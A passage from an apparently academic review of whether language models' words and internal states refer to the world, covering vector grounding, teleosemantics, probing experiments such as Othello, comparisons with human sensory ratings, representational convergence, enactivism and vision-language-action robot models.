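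The oxygen problem is a real problem about how "water" first acquired its reference, but it is as much a problem for people as for machines. Mandelkern and Linzen can leave it to a theory of human language, because they need to claim only that a model can take over a reference that people have already fixed. The dispute is therefore about what it takes to pass a reference on, and Kripke's condition matters more to that question than Ostertag's puzzle does.

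Training may do for a model what the intention does for a person. It pushes the model towards using "Napoleon" as the texts do, since a model that treated the name as an aardvark's would make worse predictions. The random program and the aardvark's owner do not keep to the human use in this way. Training is not an intention, and anyone who thinks that all reference depends on what a speaker means will not accept it as a substitute. But Kripke's example shows only that something must keep a speaker's use of a name in line with how others use it.

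For Mandelkern and Linzen, the question is whether models belong to human linguistic communities. Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, suggests applying the standard people use with each other. Since nobody can inspect another person's private link to Paris, people judge whether someone is talking about Paris by how they use the word, such as whether they can tell Paris in France from Paris in Texas, explain how it relates to other places and accept corrections. Language models do much of this, though a correction usually lasts only as long as the conversation. By this standard they are at least partial members, and Rhee concludes that they may have a derivative form of reference, inherited from people.

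Rhee also points out that the externalist's chain of uses can explain why "Paris" in a model's output refers to a city, but not how anything inside the model helps it use the word correctly. Luke refers to Peano while knowing nothing about him, but grounded understanding requires more than Luke has, because it requires internal states that guide the use of words.

### The vector grounding problem

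Coelho Mollo and Millière, who first circulated their paper in 2023, ask how the vectors inside a language model could be about things in the world without depending on anyone's interpretation of them. They call this the vector grounding problem. Words that occur in similar contexts have vectors that lie close together, so the vectors are less arbitrary than the symbols in Harnad's programs, but they could still be related only to one another.

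People mean several things by "grounding", and Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five.

| Kind of grounding | What it connects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Referential | A representation and the thing it is about | "Paris" and the city |
| Sensorimotor | A word and representations used in sensing or moving | "Football" and a representation of kicking |
| Relational | A word and other words | "Bachelor" and "unmarried" |
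| Communicative | Two speakers' interpretations of what they say | A listener asks a speaker to rephrase an unclear remark |
| Epistemic | Words and a store of facts | A medical program looks up symptoms in a set of rules |

Only referential grounding connects representations to the world itself. The other kinds of grounding connect them to further representations, whose own connection to the world still needs explaining. The one partial exception is that relations among words may be enough to ground a word like "and", whose meaning may consist entirely in the inferences it allows.

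Their own account draws on teleosemantics. According to *The Vector Grounding Problem*, a system's internal states are referentially grounded if they meet two conditions.

1. They stand in appropriate causal-informational relations to the world.
2. They have a history of selection that has given them the function of carrying this information.

The first condition requires a correlation with a causal basis, such as the one between smoke and fire. This is looser than Dretske's definition of information, which required certainty. The second condition makes error possible, as in other forms of teleosemantics. Coelho Mollo and Millière add that the system must use the state because of the information it carries.

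Language models meet the first condition indirectly. People write about fires because there are fires, so the patterns in their writing depend partly on how fires behave. Even word order can reflect the order of events, as in "I came, I saw, I conquered". The models' connection to things depends on other people, but so do many of the connections humans have. Most people have never been near enriched uranium but can still think about it because others have told them about it.

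### What training selects for

The second condition is harder to meet, because a next-token prediction is correct when it matches the text, whether or not the text is true. If training selected a state only for making such predictions, the state's function might be only to track words.

Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore rely mainly on the later stage of training, when developers make models more helpful and accurate. Suppose a model asked for the capital of Australia gives two answers, "Sydney" and "Canberra". Judges who care only about accuracy prefer "Canberra". Training then makes answers like the preferred one more likely, while keeping the model fairly close to its earlier behaviour. Over many such comparisons, training strengthens internal states that carry information about things like capitals and so help the model give true answers. Because success now depends on facts about the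 world, these states acquire the function of tracking the world.

A model can represent the world without being right every time. If a state's function is to track which city is Australia's capital, it misrepresents the capital when it leads the model to answer "Sydney". On this account, some fabricated outputs are errors about the world, not just strings that people find false.

Jumbly Grindrod objects that it would be odd if such a marginal procedure made the difference between having content and lacking it, since models were already impressive before it. Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that whether a system's states have content has little to do with how impressive the system is. The signal in a frog's visual system, for example, may well have content even though a frog is not an impressive system.

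They accept the stranger consequence that two models with exactly the same weights could differ in what their states are about. Suppose one model went through both stages of training, while the other went through only the first and reached the same weights by an extraordinary coincidence. The two would give the same answers, but the model that skipped the second stage would lack any content that depends on it. Nobody will ever encounter such a pair, but the case shows that, on this theory, researchers could not settle what a model's states are about by examining the model alone. They would also need to know how it was trained.

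Coelho Mollo and Millière argue more tentatively that predicting text can sometimes be enough. The same situation can be described in many ways, so a model can predict text more efficiently by keeping track of the situation than by memorising every description. Models that learned to predict moves in a board game offer some support for this, but ordinary text is far less orderly than a game.

The argument from later training faces a difficulty that also came up for the frog. Judges can reward only what they believe to be true. If they all shared a mistake about the capital of Australia, training would favour the mistake. A critic can say that the states were selected for tracking what the judges accept, and that the truth mattered only because the judges mostly knew it. Neander's theory makes this difficulty worse, because it depends on which of two things the system responded to as a means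 of responding to the other, and here accuracy helped only by winning approval.

The difficulty is less serious when no person judges the model's output. Developers also use automatic checks, such as running a program the model wrote, and whether the program crashes doesn't depend on what anyone believes about it. But facts about cities and people usually reach the model through human beliefs, and it is not settled whether the model's states have the function of tracking the facts or the beliefs.

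### Why images and a body may not help

If grounding depends on selection, adding a camera does not guarantee it. Coelho Mollo and Millière discuss CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match pictures with their captions. CLIP connects words to images, which is a limited kind of sensorimotor grounding, but its training rewards only correct matches. They doubt that this gives its states the function of tracking anything beyond the matching task.

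Many vision-language models instead add an image encoder to an existing language model. If the language model already had referentially grounded states, the combined model inherits them, and the encoder adds nothing to them as long as the language model's weights stay fixed. The same holds for a robot body if the success or failure of its movements never changes the weights. Images and a body are therefore not sufficient for referential grounding, and if the argument from later training works, they are not necessary either.

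Coelho Mollo and Millière may be right that access to images does not guarantee grounding, but CLIP is not a clear example of a model that lacks it. A caption that mentions a dog usually belongs to a picture with a dog in it, so a state that tracks dogs would help CLIP match captions to pictures. Coelho Mollo and Millière think that predicting text can favour states that track the situation the text describes, and matching captions could presumably do the same for the scene a picture shows.

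In a 2026 blog post about the paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière add that newer robot models learn from images, movements and instructions together, so training can select some of their states because they produce successful actions.

Coelho Mollo and Millière make a claim about grounding, not understanding. Cells in the visual cortex may represent edges, but nobody thinks they understand edges or know anything about them. One reader of the post objected that engineers also tune the settings of simple automatic controllers to guide behaviour successfully, and asked what the difference was. Coelho Mollo and Millière could accept that some very simple devices have content, because they set such a low bar for having it. Burge would not, since he thinks that talk of accuracy adds nothing to an explanation of a thermostat.

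### Whether grounding can be borrowed

Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, argues that teleosemantics applies to frogs but not to language models. Frogs that misidentified flies went hungry, whereas training selects a language model's states for producing acceptable text. The judges who rate its answers have contact with the world, but the model receives only a score for its text. In Cojocariu's view, the model is connected to the world only through the judges.

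He also distinguishes causal ancestry from causal coupling. If someone removes the fly, the signal in the frog's visual system stops. Fires are among the distant causes of a language model's weights, but no fire controls the model's current states. He illustrates the difference with settlers who take a language model trained on Earth to Mars. For the settlers, "outside" soon comes to imply a deadly lack of air, and "heavy" no longer means what it did in Earth's gravity. The model keeps suggesting that they step outside for fresh air until someone trains it on the settlers' own writing.

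The Mars case is a weak argument against referential grounding. A relative on Earth might give the same foolish advice in a letter, and it would still be about going outside, which is exactly why it would be dangerous. Requiring present coupling would also mean that nobody could think about Napoleon, since nothing he does now affects anyone's thoughts. Cojocariu compares a language model to an accurate map drawn from other maps by someone who never visited the place, but a map copied from a good map of Paris still represents Paris.

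The case against grounded understanding is much stronger, because such understanding requires states that guide words correctly when conditions change. The settlers' words change because their surroundings affect them. A text-only model depends on someone to tell it what has changed, either in the conversation or in further training, and until then its states may reflect conditions that no longer hold.

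Cojocariu would say that thoughts about Napoleon are different because the people who have them are in contact with plenty of other things. A child can follow a cat with her eyes before she learns the word "cat", and in his view reference has to build on encounters like this. Harnad now takes a similar position. In *Language writ large* (2025), a dialogue with GPT-4, he allows that words can ground other words, as "horse" and "stripes" ground "zebra", but calls this indirect grounding parasitic on direct grounding through the senses. Language models have no direct grounding, so he concludes that ChatGPT does not understand what it writes. He suspects it does so well partly because language on such a large scale has regularities of its own, including some resemblance between the form of sentences and what they describe.

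An anonymous contributor to *Vector Grounding?* (2023), a post on Harnad's blog, objected that language models are grounded indirectly through other people's experience, just as blind people know about the visual world from what sighted people tell them. The comparison does not settle the matter, because blind people can connect what they hear to their own experience, such as touching a horse and feeling where its mane is. A text-only model has no such experience to start from.

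Everyone in this dispute agrees that words must at some point be connected to things through someone's senses. They disagree about whether those senses must belong to the system that uses the words. Harnad's dictionary example does not show that they must, because it leaves out the people who wrote the dictionary and the things they were describing. If Putnam can refer to kinds of tree by relying on experts, there is no obvious reason why a system without eyes could not do so too. Harnad's demand that the system have its own senses is more plausible for understanding, which he thinks also involves a feeling of understanding. Coelho Mollo and Millière make no claim about that.

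Given the same dependence on people, language models could also be described as avoiding the grounding problem without solving it. On this view, people have already connected words to things and do so again when they read a model's output, so the model only has to arrange the words well. This would explain how a model could be useful, as a printed encyclopedia is, even if none of its states were about anything.

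Coelho Mollo and Millière can agree that all the grounding originally comes from people. A pupil's knowledge of uranium also comes from other people, but it is still the pupil's own knowledge. They ask whether a model's states now depend on someone's interpretation to be about anything. If training has given a state the function of tracking which city is a country's capital, the state is right or wrong regardless of who reads the answer, and a reader could misunderstand what the model represented. The circumvention argument therefore needs the premise that training selects only for arranging words. That premise is doubtful where training rewards answers for being accurate, and more plausible for a model that has only learned to predict text.

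Even if some of a model's states are grounded, they may represent something other than what its words refer to. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that models could have partly "alien" contents, since they learn under pressures unlike any that shaped human concepts. A model's word "wolf" could then refer to wolves, because that is how people use it, while the state that produced the word tracked something closer to snow. A reader who correctly understood the word would then be wrong about what the model had detected.

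## What language models represent of the perceptible world

If the state behind a model's word "wolf" might really track snow, we need a way to find out what its internal states track. This is easier to find out in neural networks than in brains, because researchers can record every number inside a network and change any of them.

### Reading a state and changing it

Researchers usually start by training a probe to read a property off a model's states. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) used probes on a small language model trained only on moves in the board game Othello. Players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 by 8 board, and each move flips the opponent's discs that it traps in a line. The model received each game as a list of tile names, such as C5 or E3, without a board, rules or colours. After training on 20 million computer-generated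 games, it predicted an illegal move only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. Memorisation cannot explain this result, because a model trained without the games that open with C5, a quarter of all possible games, still predicted illegal moves only 0.02% of the time.

The legal moves depend on where the black and white discs are, so Li and colleagues trained probes to predict the contents of each tile from the model's states. A linear probe, which only multiplies the numbers in a vector by fixed weights and adds them up, got at least 20% of the tiles wrong. A non-linear probe, which is a small neural network, got only 1.7% wrong in the best layer, compared with roughly 26% on an untrained model. This comparison matters because even a random network preserves some information about its input.

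A probe can be accurate even if the model does not use the decoded information, just as much of the visual detail in the squiggle experiments went unused. A powerful probe might also compute the board state from a record of the moves, even if the model itself does not represent the board.

Li and colleagues therefore changed the model's states and watched what happened.

1. They chose one tile, for example E6, which the probe read as white.
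2. They adjusted the model's state x in small steps until the probe read E6 as black. Each step replaced x with x − α ∂L/∂x, where L measures how far the probe's reading is from the altered board and α sets the size of the step.
3. They did the same in each later layer, because those layers also receive information from states that still reflect the original board.
4. They checked whether the model now suggested moves that were legal on the altered board.

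The model's suggested moves changed to suit the altered board. Random damage to the model's internal state would also have changed them, but it would have been very unlikely to produce the right moves for a different position. This is much stronger evidence that the model used an internal record of the board than the probe's accuracy is.

Later work confirmed this but overturned the finding about linear probes. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), labelled each tile as "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the perspective of the player about to move. Linear probes could then read the board well. The earlier probes had been trained to detect "black" and "white", but the model used the same pattern for black discs on one turn and white discs on the next. As *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024)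 explains, a simple linear change to the model's internal state was then enough to alter its moves. So a probe may fail only because researchers looked for the wrong property. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found that a linear probe works even on a model with a single layer, which suggests that tracking the board takes less machinery than one might expect.

A model can predict moves well but represent the board less accurately. Li and colleagues also trained a model on a much smaller set of championship games. It suggested legal moves about 95% of the time, but the best non-linear probe misclassified 9.4% of tiles, or roughly six per board. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) describe how some networks memorise their training examples for a long time, then suddenly start to answer new ones correctly,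 usually while becoming simpler inside. But they also cite evidence that large models memorise passages word for word and rely on shallow correlations. A single model can use both kinds of mechanism, so researchers need to ask for each task whether it has learned the structure behind its data.

Two well-known studies looked for similar structure in models trained on ordinary text, which is much messier than Othello's tiny world of exact rules. In 2021, Abdou and colleagues found that the arrangement of colour words inside text-only models partly matches how similar the colours look to people. In 2024, Gurnee and Tegmark used linear probes to recover where places are and when things happened. Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026), in *The Grounding Gap*, count both among the evidence that text carries structure from outside language. Recovering a city's longitude with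 a probe doesn't establish whether the model uses that longitude when asked for directions.

Researchers can break a model's vectors into simpler features, as Agate did with the duck-rabbit, and look at what activates each one, so they don't have to choose a property in advance. Beckmann and Queloz discuss a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, a model from 2024, that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in many languages and in pictures. Its strongest responses occur only when the bridge is present. When researchers forced the feature to ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, it answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. This shows that the feature can affect what the model says, but such a large change tells us less about what a representation does at its usual strength than the Othello experiment does, where researchers changed one tile and could work out exactly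 which moves should follow.

### How models and people rate words

Researchers have also asked models about sensory experience and compared their answers with people's. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) asked four models to rate about 4,400 words. Some questions asked about qualities not specific to the senses, such as how exciting or positive a word is. Others asked how much people experience a thing through each of six senses, including smell and touch, or through movements of five parts of the body. Thousands of people had already answered the same questions.

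People also disagree with one another, so the researchers checked whether each model agreed with individual people less than people agreed among themselves. They found no credible evidence that it did in 16 of 28 comparisons on non-sensory features, 4 of 24 on sensory features and 2 of 20 on movement. All six of those sensory and movement comparisons involved GPT-4. The other models tested were GPT-3.5, PaLM and Gemini, and all four belong to an earlier generation.

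GPT-4 and Gemini trained on images as well as text, while GPT-3.5 and PaLM trained only on text. GPT-4 improved most over GPT-3.5 on the features most closely related to vision. The strength of a feature's relation to vision accounted for 70% of the variation in improvement between features from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, and 26% from PaLM to Gemini. This fits the idea that training on images helps, but the companies also changed other things between models, and Xu and colleagues could not separate the effects.

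*Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares vision-language models with the text-only models they were built from. The models answered questions such as which fruit has the roughest skin, without seeing any pictures. Across four pairs, the vision-language models scored 2.3 percentage points higher on average. The best model in the study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, got 69% right, and people got 86%. Adding images to a model already trained on a lot of text therefore seems to teach it little about how things look, sound and feel, at least with the methods these developers used.

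Chlapanis and colleagues tested 21 newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and found that how closely the models matched people depended heavily on the task. When models rated words on 14 given features, the best model's ratings correlated with people's at 0.76, close to the estimated limit of 0.87 set by human disagreement. But when models listed whatever came to mind for abstract words such as "justice", no model's pattern of answers correlated with people's above 0.38, although the limit was above 0.9. The models listed more associated words and fewer feelings than people did. Larger models gave better ratings but not more human-like lists.

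The researchers also looked inside two small models for features that tracked the human ratings. For some sensory qualities, the best feature matched the human ratings more closely than the model's own ratings did. So a model may have a state that tracks which things smell even if it answers questions about smell poorly.

Low agreement with human ratings is also easy to fix. Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on human ratings. The similarity between its ratings of English words and people's rose from 0.19 to 0.72, and training on Dutch ratings raised it to 0.58. Training on questions and answers about the senses helped much less. The model did not smell or touch anything. On a teleosemantic theory, this training would give its states the function of tracking how people rate smells,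 which is not quite the same as tracking smells. Close agreement with human ratings is therefore weak evidence that a model's states are about what the ratings describe.

### Colour without sight

People blind from birth also learn about colour mainly from what others tell them. They show how much a person can learn about it from language, though unlike a text-only model, they have other senses to draw on.

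According to *Consensus Paper*, a review of research on abstract concepts, many blind people know that red is closer to orange than to green, and that colours form a circle. *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?* (Barilari, de Heering and colleagues, 2018) found that blind people share the intuition that red is heavier than yellow, though less strongly than sighted people do. *Adjectives improve color perception in visually impaired people through multisensory stimulation* (2026) reports that blind and sighted people agree more about the colours of bananas and stop signs than about those of artefacts whose colour has no function.

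Blind people's knowledge of how things look has gaps, however. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* (2025) describes an experiment in which most blind participants could name the colours of fruit and vegetables but did not use colour to sort them into groups. This resembles the difference Chlapanis and colleagues found between what models can rate and what they mention unprompted. Xie and Alanwar (2026) note in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* that blind people's knowledge of how animals look mostly agrees with sighted people's, but that they learn colour least well.

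Despite these gaps, a blind person who says that strawberries are red is referring to their colour, and is right about it. So the low sensory scores that Xu and colleagues found may show that a model's concepts are thin, but they do not show that its words fail to refer.

### Whether text and image models converge

In 2024, Huh and colleagues suggested that as neural networks improve, their internal representations converge on a single representation of reality, whether the networks learn from text, pictures or sound. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. If they are right, a text-only model might represent the world much as a model trained on photographs does.

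We cannot compare the two models' vectors directly, because the numbers in them mean different things. Huh and colleagues instead asked whether the two models place the same things close together. Suppose we have five photographs with captions, of a wolf in snow, a husky in snow, a polar bear, a coyote in a desert and a snowman. We give the photographs to an image model and the captions to a language model, and find the two nearest neighbours of each item in each model. For the wolf, the image model might pick the husky and the polar bear, and the language model the husky and the coyote. They share one neighbour out of two, so the wolf scores 0.5. In general, the score for item i is

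sᵢ = (number of neighbours that both models pick) ÷ k,

where k is the number of neighbours we look for. The overall score is the average across all items. If the five items scored 0.5, 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, it would be 0.5. That sounds respectable, but with only four other items to choose from, two models that picked neighbours at random would also average 0.5. Huh and colleagues used 1,024 items and ten neighbours, for which chance is about 0.01.

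Wang, Isola and Cheung (2025), in *Words That Make Language Models Perceive*, found that a prompt can raise this score. They asked text-only models to imagine seeing what a caption described, let them write 128 tokens, and averaged their internal vectors over that text. The vectors' nearest neighbours then matched an image model's more closely than without the instruction. Asking the models to imagine hearing the scene raised the match with an audio model instead. Given the caption "Nasi goreng Pattaya" without the instruction, a model wrote that this was a local dish, and the caption's nearest neighbours included a species of lizard from Sri Lanka and a cultural centre in South Korea. With the instruction, the model wrote about fried rice, omelette and sauce, and the caption's neighbours were other dishes.

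Adding random visual words to the captions lowered the score, so the descriptions had to suit the scene. The models evidently encode a good deal about how things look that they do not use until prompted. The title's word "perceive" is still too strong, because no image reached the language model. Its description of the omelette drew on what people had written about such dishes, and would have been much the same if the scene had contained no omelette.

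Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) tested the hypothesis at a much larger scale in *Back into Plato's Cave*. With few items to choose from, two models can agree on a neighbour because nothing closer is available. With many more photographs, they might make different but reasonable choices. An image model might match a photograph of a car with one of another car seen from the same angle, while a language model matches the first photograph's caption with one about the same make of car.

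When the researchers increased the number of items from 1,024 to 15 million but still looked for ten neighbours, the overlap between a text model and an image model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of text models and pairs of image models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62. The overlap between text and images stayed stable only when the researchers kept the number of neighbours at 1% of the items, which tests agreement on broad categories. Longer captions narrowed the gap, but only up to 100 to 250 words. Stronger language models did not continue to match images better, at least when strength was measured by tests of reasoning and knowledge.

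This result seriously weakens the hypothesis. Text and image models both place cars near cars and food near food, but they arrange the items within a category differently. The result also limits what we can conclude from the effect of sensory prompts, because Wang and colleagues used sets of about a thousand items. Their prompt moved the fried rice closer to other food, which is agreement at the level of categories.

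### How a word becomes linked to its surroundings

These comparisons use fully trained models. In *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models*, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026) tracked how a link between words and surroundings formed during training, in experiments first released in 2025. They used transcripts of conversations with young children that include notes about what was happening, such as a child taking a book from its mother. Each word had two unrelated tokens, one for the notes and one for speech, so the network was not given any connection between "book" in the notes and "book" in speech.

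The researchers then tested whether a note helped the network predict speech. After a note that a child had asked for a new book, the network had to complete the spoken sentence "I love this". They compared the probability of "book" with its probability when the note mentioned a toy instead. Their measure of the link is the average of

log P(spoken "book" | note about a book) − log P(spoken "book" | note about something else).

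If the right note raised the probability from 0.02 to 0.08, for example, the difference would be log 4, or about 1.4.

This number grew steadily during training in Transformers, the design behind most language models, and also grew in Mamba-2, a newer design. It hardly grew in LSTMs, an older kind of network. The researchers think this is because an LSTM compresses everything it has read into a running summary and cannot look up a particular item. The LSTMs learned which notes and words occurred together but did not use this to make better predictions. In the other networks, simple co-occurrence explained the link fairly well early in training and less well later, while the link continued to strengthen.

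The researchers also found that the link was carried by attention heads, mostly in the middle layers of a 12-layer Transformer. Attention heads bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. Switching these heads off raised the network's surprisal (−log P) at the correct word from 4.77 to 5.62, while switching off the same number of other heads left it almost unchanged at 4.76. The pattern was similar but weaker when pictures replaced the notes.

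In the main experiment, both ends of the link are tokens, and the researchers accept that it could equally count as a study of how symbols become connected to each other. Harnad's learner with a Chinese-Chinese dictionary could make such connections. The version with pictures comes closer to grounding because one end of the link is a state produced by an image of a book. It shows how a network connects a word to its visual input, but not what makes that input about a book. It also shows that training on prediction alone can produce a state that responds to the scene and influences the next word, and grounded understanding needs such states.

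### Why structure does not settle reference

Together, these experiments make it implausible that language models learn only which words tend to follow which. Text contains much of the structure of what people write about, and training can put that structure into a model's states, though more reliably for broad categories than for fine detail. Xie and Alanwar describe a word as an index into a table that speakers share. They argue that a model can learn from text how the entries are related but has to infer their sensory content from the neighbouring entries.

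Othello shows why relations may not be enough. Reflecting the board across the diagonal from A1 to H8 moves C5 to E3, but it leaves the starting position unchanged and turns every legal game into another legal game. States that match the board's structure therefore match its reflection equally well. A state is about C5 rather than E3 because it responds to the token "C5", which people use for that tile.

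The world has fewer symmetries than an Othello board, so structure might further narrow down what a model's states represent. Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, describe how Schnaus and colleagues tried to match the vectors of image and language models without telling the program which word belonged to which picture. In the best case with ten categories, the program matched all of them correctly. This partially answers the objection that structural mappings are too easy to find, since nobody invented the relations to fit. Koepke and colleagues reply that such methods have worked only on small, tidy datasets. The method also matches a word only to a state of an image model, and doesn't explain what makes that state about wolves or cars.

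A few fixed links between words and images make the task much easier. In work by Aho and colleagues that Ramidi and Scharp also describe, a program given 21 pairs of words and images could match new ones correctly about 80% of the time, and with 83 pairs it reached 90%. The given pairs play the same role as Harnad's directly grounded words, but somebody had to supply them from outside the structure.

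Putnam's Twin Earth shows that even a perfect match would not settle what a model's words refer to. Suppose that people on Twin Earth, where the liquid called "water" is XYZ rather than H₂O, have written the same texts as we have and train a model on them in exactly the same way. The two models would have identical weights, so every probe, intervention and neighbour score would give the same result. But "water" would refer to XYZ in their model's output and to H₂O in ours. *Symbols and grounding in large language models* proposes looking for measurable differences between the representations of grounded and ungrounded models, and suggests that if there are none, there is little reason to think grounding matters. That is a reasonable test of whether a language model is a good model of the human mind, but it could not tell us what the model's words refer to, because in the Twin Earth case the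 difference lies outside both models.

Ramidi and Scharp think that a vector carries information only through its relations to other vectors. They deny that a geometry shared by many models would reveal a deeper level of reality, since it might just reflect that all the data come from people living on Earth. People choose what to photograph as well as what to write about, so even models that share no data learn from data shaped by the same human interests.

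How much this matters depends on what a state is meant to represent. The computer-generated Othello games never took place on a physical board, and a position in such a game is little more than the moves it allows. Once people's labels fix which tile is which, a state with the right structure and the right effect on the model's moves plausibly represents that position. Water is different, because a state with all the right relations to rivers, rain and thirst would fit XYZ just as well.

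## Whether acting in the world is needed

If the structure of text does not determine what a model's states are about, acting in the world might. A robot that reaches for a cup interacts with the cup itself, and it can miss. Some philosophers think that seeing is a kind of skilled action. If they are right, a system that only receives images might not perceive anything.

### Seeing as a skill

Kevin O'Regan and Alva Noë defended this idea in *A Sensorimotor Account of Vision and Visual Consciousness* (2001). On their theory, seeing is exploring one's surroundings with practical knowledge of how sensory input changes with movement. When a person walks towards a wall, its image on the retina expands, and when they close their eyes, it disappears. Closing the eyes does not affect sounds, but turning the head changes how loud they are in each ear. O'Regan and Noë think such differences explain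 why seeing feels so unlike hearing, although both depend on similar electrical signals in the brain.

O'Regan and Noë allow that a missile guidance system has a kind of mastery of how sensory input changes with movement. It relies on regularities such as the way an aeroplane's image grows in the missile's camera when the missile speeds up behind it. But they think visual awareness also requires using this mastery in thought and planning.

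Some of their evidence comes from Paul Bach-y-Rita, who built a device that turned camera images into patterns of touch on a blind person's back. Users who moved the camera themselves came to perceive objects in front of them, but when the camera was kept still, they felt only sensations on their skin.

The most famous evidence is an experiment Richard Held and Alan Hein published in 1963. Pairs of kittens that had grown up mostly in the dark spent three hours a day in a lit carousel. One kitten walked, and its movements pulled the other around in a small gondola, so both saw much the same things. Later, the kittens that had walked put out their paws when someone lowered them towards a table, and they avoided the deep side of a glass-covered drop. The kittens that had ridden did neither, but they caught up after two days of running free in the light.

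This is good evidence that movement matters for learning to use vision, but weaker evidence that it matters for seeing itself, because the tests required the kittens to move in response to what they saw. The passive kittens could follow a moving object with their eyes, so they may have seen the drop but not learned to guide their feet by it. Richard Walk and colleagues reported in 1988 that kittens could learn to avoid a drop without moving themselves around, if they had something interesting to watch.

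Paralysis raises a more direct objection. In 1993, George Topulos and colleagues described volunteers who stayed awake and aware of their surroundings while a drug paralysed all their voluntary muscles. Kenneth Aizawa has used this study against Noë. Noë can reply that perceiving requires knowing how input would change with movement, and that people who become paralysed keep this knowledge. This reply defends the theory but makes its requirement easier for machines to meet. If the knowledge is enough, a model might acquire it from videos that people filmed while walking around.

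Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin go further in *Radicalizing Enactivism* (2013), arguing that basic perception has no content at all. Tree rings vary with a tree's age, but that doesn't make them true or false of it. Natural selection can explain why a frog's response targets flies, but Hutto and Myin deny that this gives the frog's signal accuracy conditions. In their view, a frog that snaps at a pellet has responded unsuccessfully without misrepresenting anything. They hold that content arises only with language and other shared practices in which people hold one another to standards of correctness.

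They are right that a failed response need not be an inaccurate one, but illusions are hard to describe in their terms. The Müller-Lyer lines look unequal even to someone with no inclination to treat them as unequal, so the way they look is wrong even though no response has failed. Their view also has the odd consequence that a robot that fetched cups perfectly but had no language would have no content, so giving a language model a body would not supply what it lacked.

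### From camera images to movements

A vision-language-action model turns camera images and an instruction into robot movements. Ai, Amin and colleagues describe a recent one, from the company Physical Intelligence, in *π0.7*.

1. Up to four cameras supply images, including some from the previous few seconds, and an image encoder turns them into vectors.
2. A prompt gives the task, such as "clean the kitchen", and the current step, such as "open the fridge door". A person or another model supplies the step.
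3. An image generator can add pictures of how the scene should look shortly afterwards.
4. A vision-language model with 4 billion weights processes all this, together with the positions of the robot's joints.
5. A smaller network, the action expert, uses the resulting vectors to produce the next 50 small movements.
6. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25 of them, which takes 0.3 or 0.5 seconds on most of the company's robots. Then the model plans again from new images.

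The action expert learns by a method called flow matching, which Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, set out for two similar models. During training, software mixes a recorded movement x₁ with random numbers x₀:

xₜ = (1 − t)x₀ + t x₁, where t is between 0 and 1.

The network receives the mixture and has to predict x₁ − x₀, the change from the random numbers to the movement. If the recorded joint angle is 30° and the random one is 10°, the halfway mixture is 20° and the correct prediction is +20°. A working robot has no recording, so π0.7's action expert starts from random numbers and shifts them in the predicted direction in five steps.

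Google DeepMind divides the work of controlling a robot between two models. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, describes a reasoning model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, that talks to people, plans and tracks progress, and an action model that moves the robot. When asked to put a watering can into a green bin on the bottom shelf, a humanoid robot walked to the table, picked up the can and carried it to the bin. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (Gemini Robotics Team, 2025) reports that the previous version's action model could also write short notes for its own use, such as "move the gripper to the left", before moving.

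These systems use vision less continuously than people do. *CLIFT* (2026) describes a humanoid robot whose model plans 1.6 seconds of movement and uses new visual input only after the robot has finished moving. A separate controller keeps the robot balanced. If someone moved a cup during the movement, the planned reach would not change.

### What feedback reaches which states

Gemini Robotics ER 2 sends commands to a separate model that moves the robot. If the gripper drops the can, the camera images and the vectors ER 2 computes from them change, and it can order another attempt. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* reports that the model also stopped a humanoid when a person was nearby and resumed work once the area was clear. But this feedback changes only the model's temporary states, not its weights. Google DeepMind optimised the previous version for judging how far a task had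 progressed, which may have favoured states that track what happens to objects. But a model could learn to judge progress from recordings of other robots, without ever giving a command.

A model trained on recorded robot actions does get feedback about movement that changes its weights. In π0.7, errors in the action expert's predictions change only the action expert, because the developers block them from reaching the vision-language model. The vision-language model learns separately, by predicting the recorded movements as tokens. Both parts therefore learn from what a robot did, not from whether their own predictions would have worked. If the model predicts a reach around the left of a bottle and the recorded robot reached around the right, the prediction counts as an error even if both movements would have reached the cup.

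Ai and colleagues also include recordings of failures, which a model would normally learn to imitate, so people mark the mistakes and score each recording from 1 to 5. When the robot is working, its prompt specifies quality 5 and no mistakes. The model thus learns about success and failure from labels on earlier, recorded attempts.

In the third kind of system, the outcomes of the model's own attempts change its weights. Physical Intelligence's *π\*0.6* (2025) compares this to learning to assemble boxes, where a teacher demonstrates and corrects before the learner practises. The company used reinforcement learning, which makes movements that led to success more likely. A state that helped the robot fold a box could therefore persist because of that success. π0.7 later trained on recordings of this practice, so one model's successes also shaped another.

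Many robots in use fall between these cases. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) describes how developers test a model on their robot and use the model's failures to decide what data to collect next. The failures affect the weights only through people's choices about what to show the model.

### Following the words or the scene

A model that learns from recordings may not learn to use the instructions it is given. If every recording of a scene shows the robot picking up the soup, the model can predict the movement without using the instruction. *LangForce* (2026) reports that a model trained without instructions succeeded 44.6% of the time across 24 simulated tasks, compared with 47.8% for one trained with them. The test scenes closely resembled the training scenes, so a model could usually infer the task from the picture.

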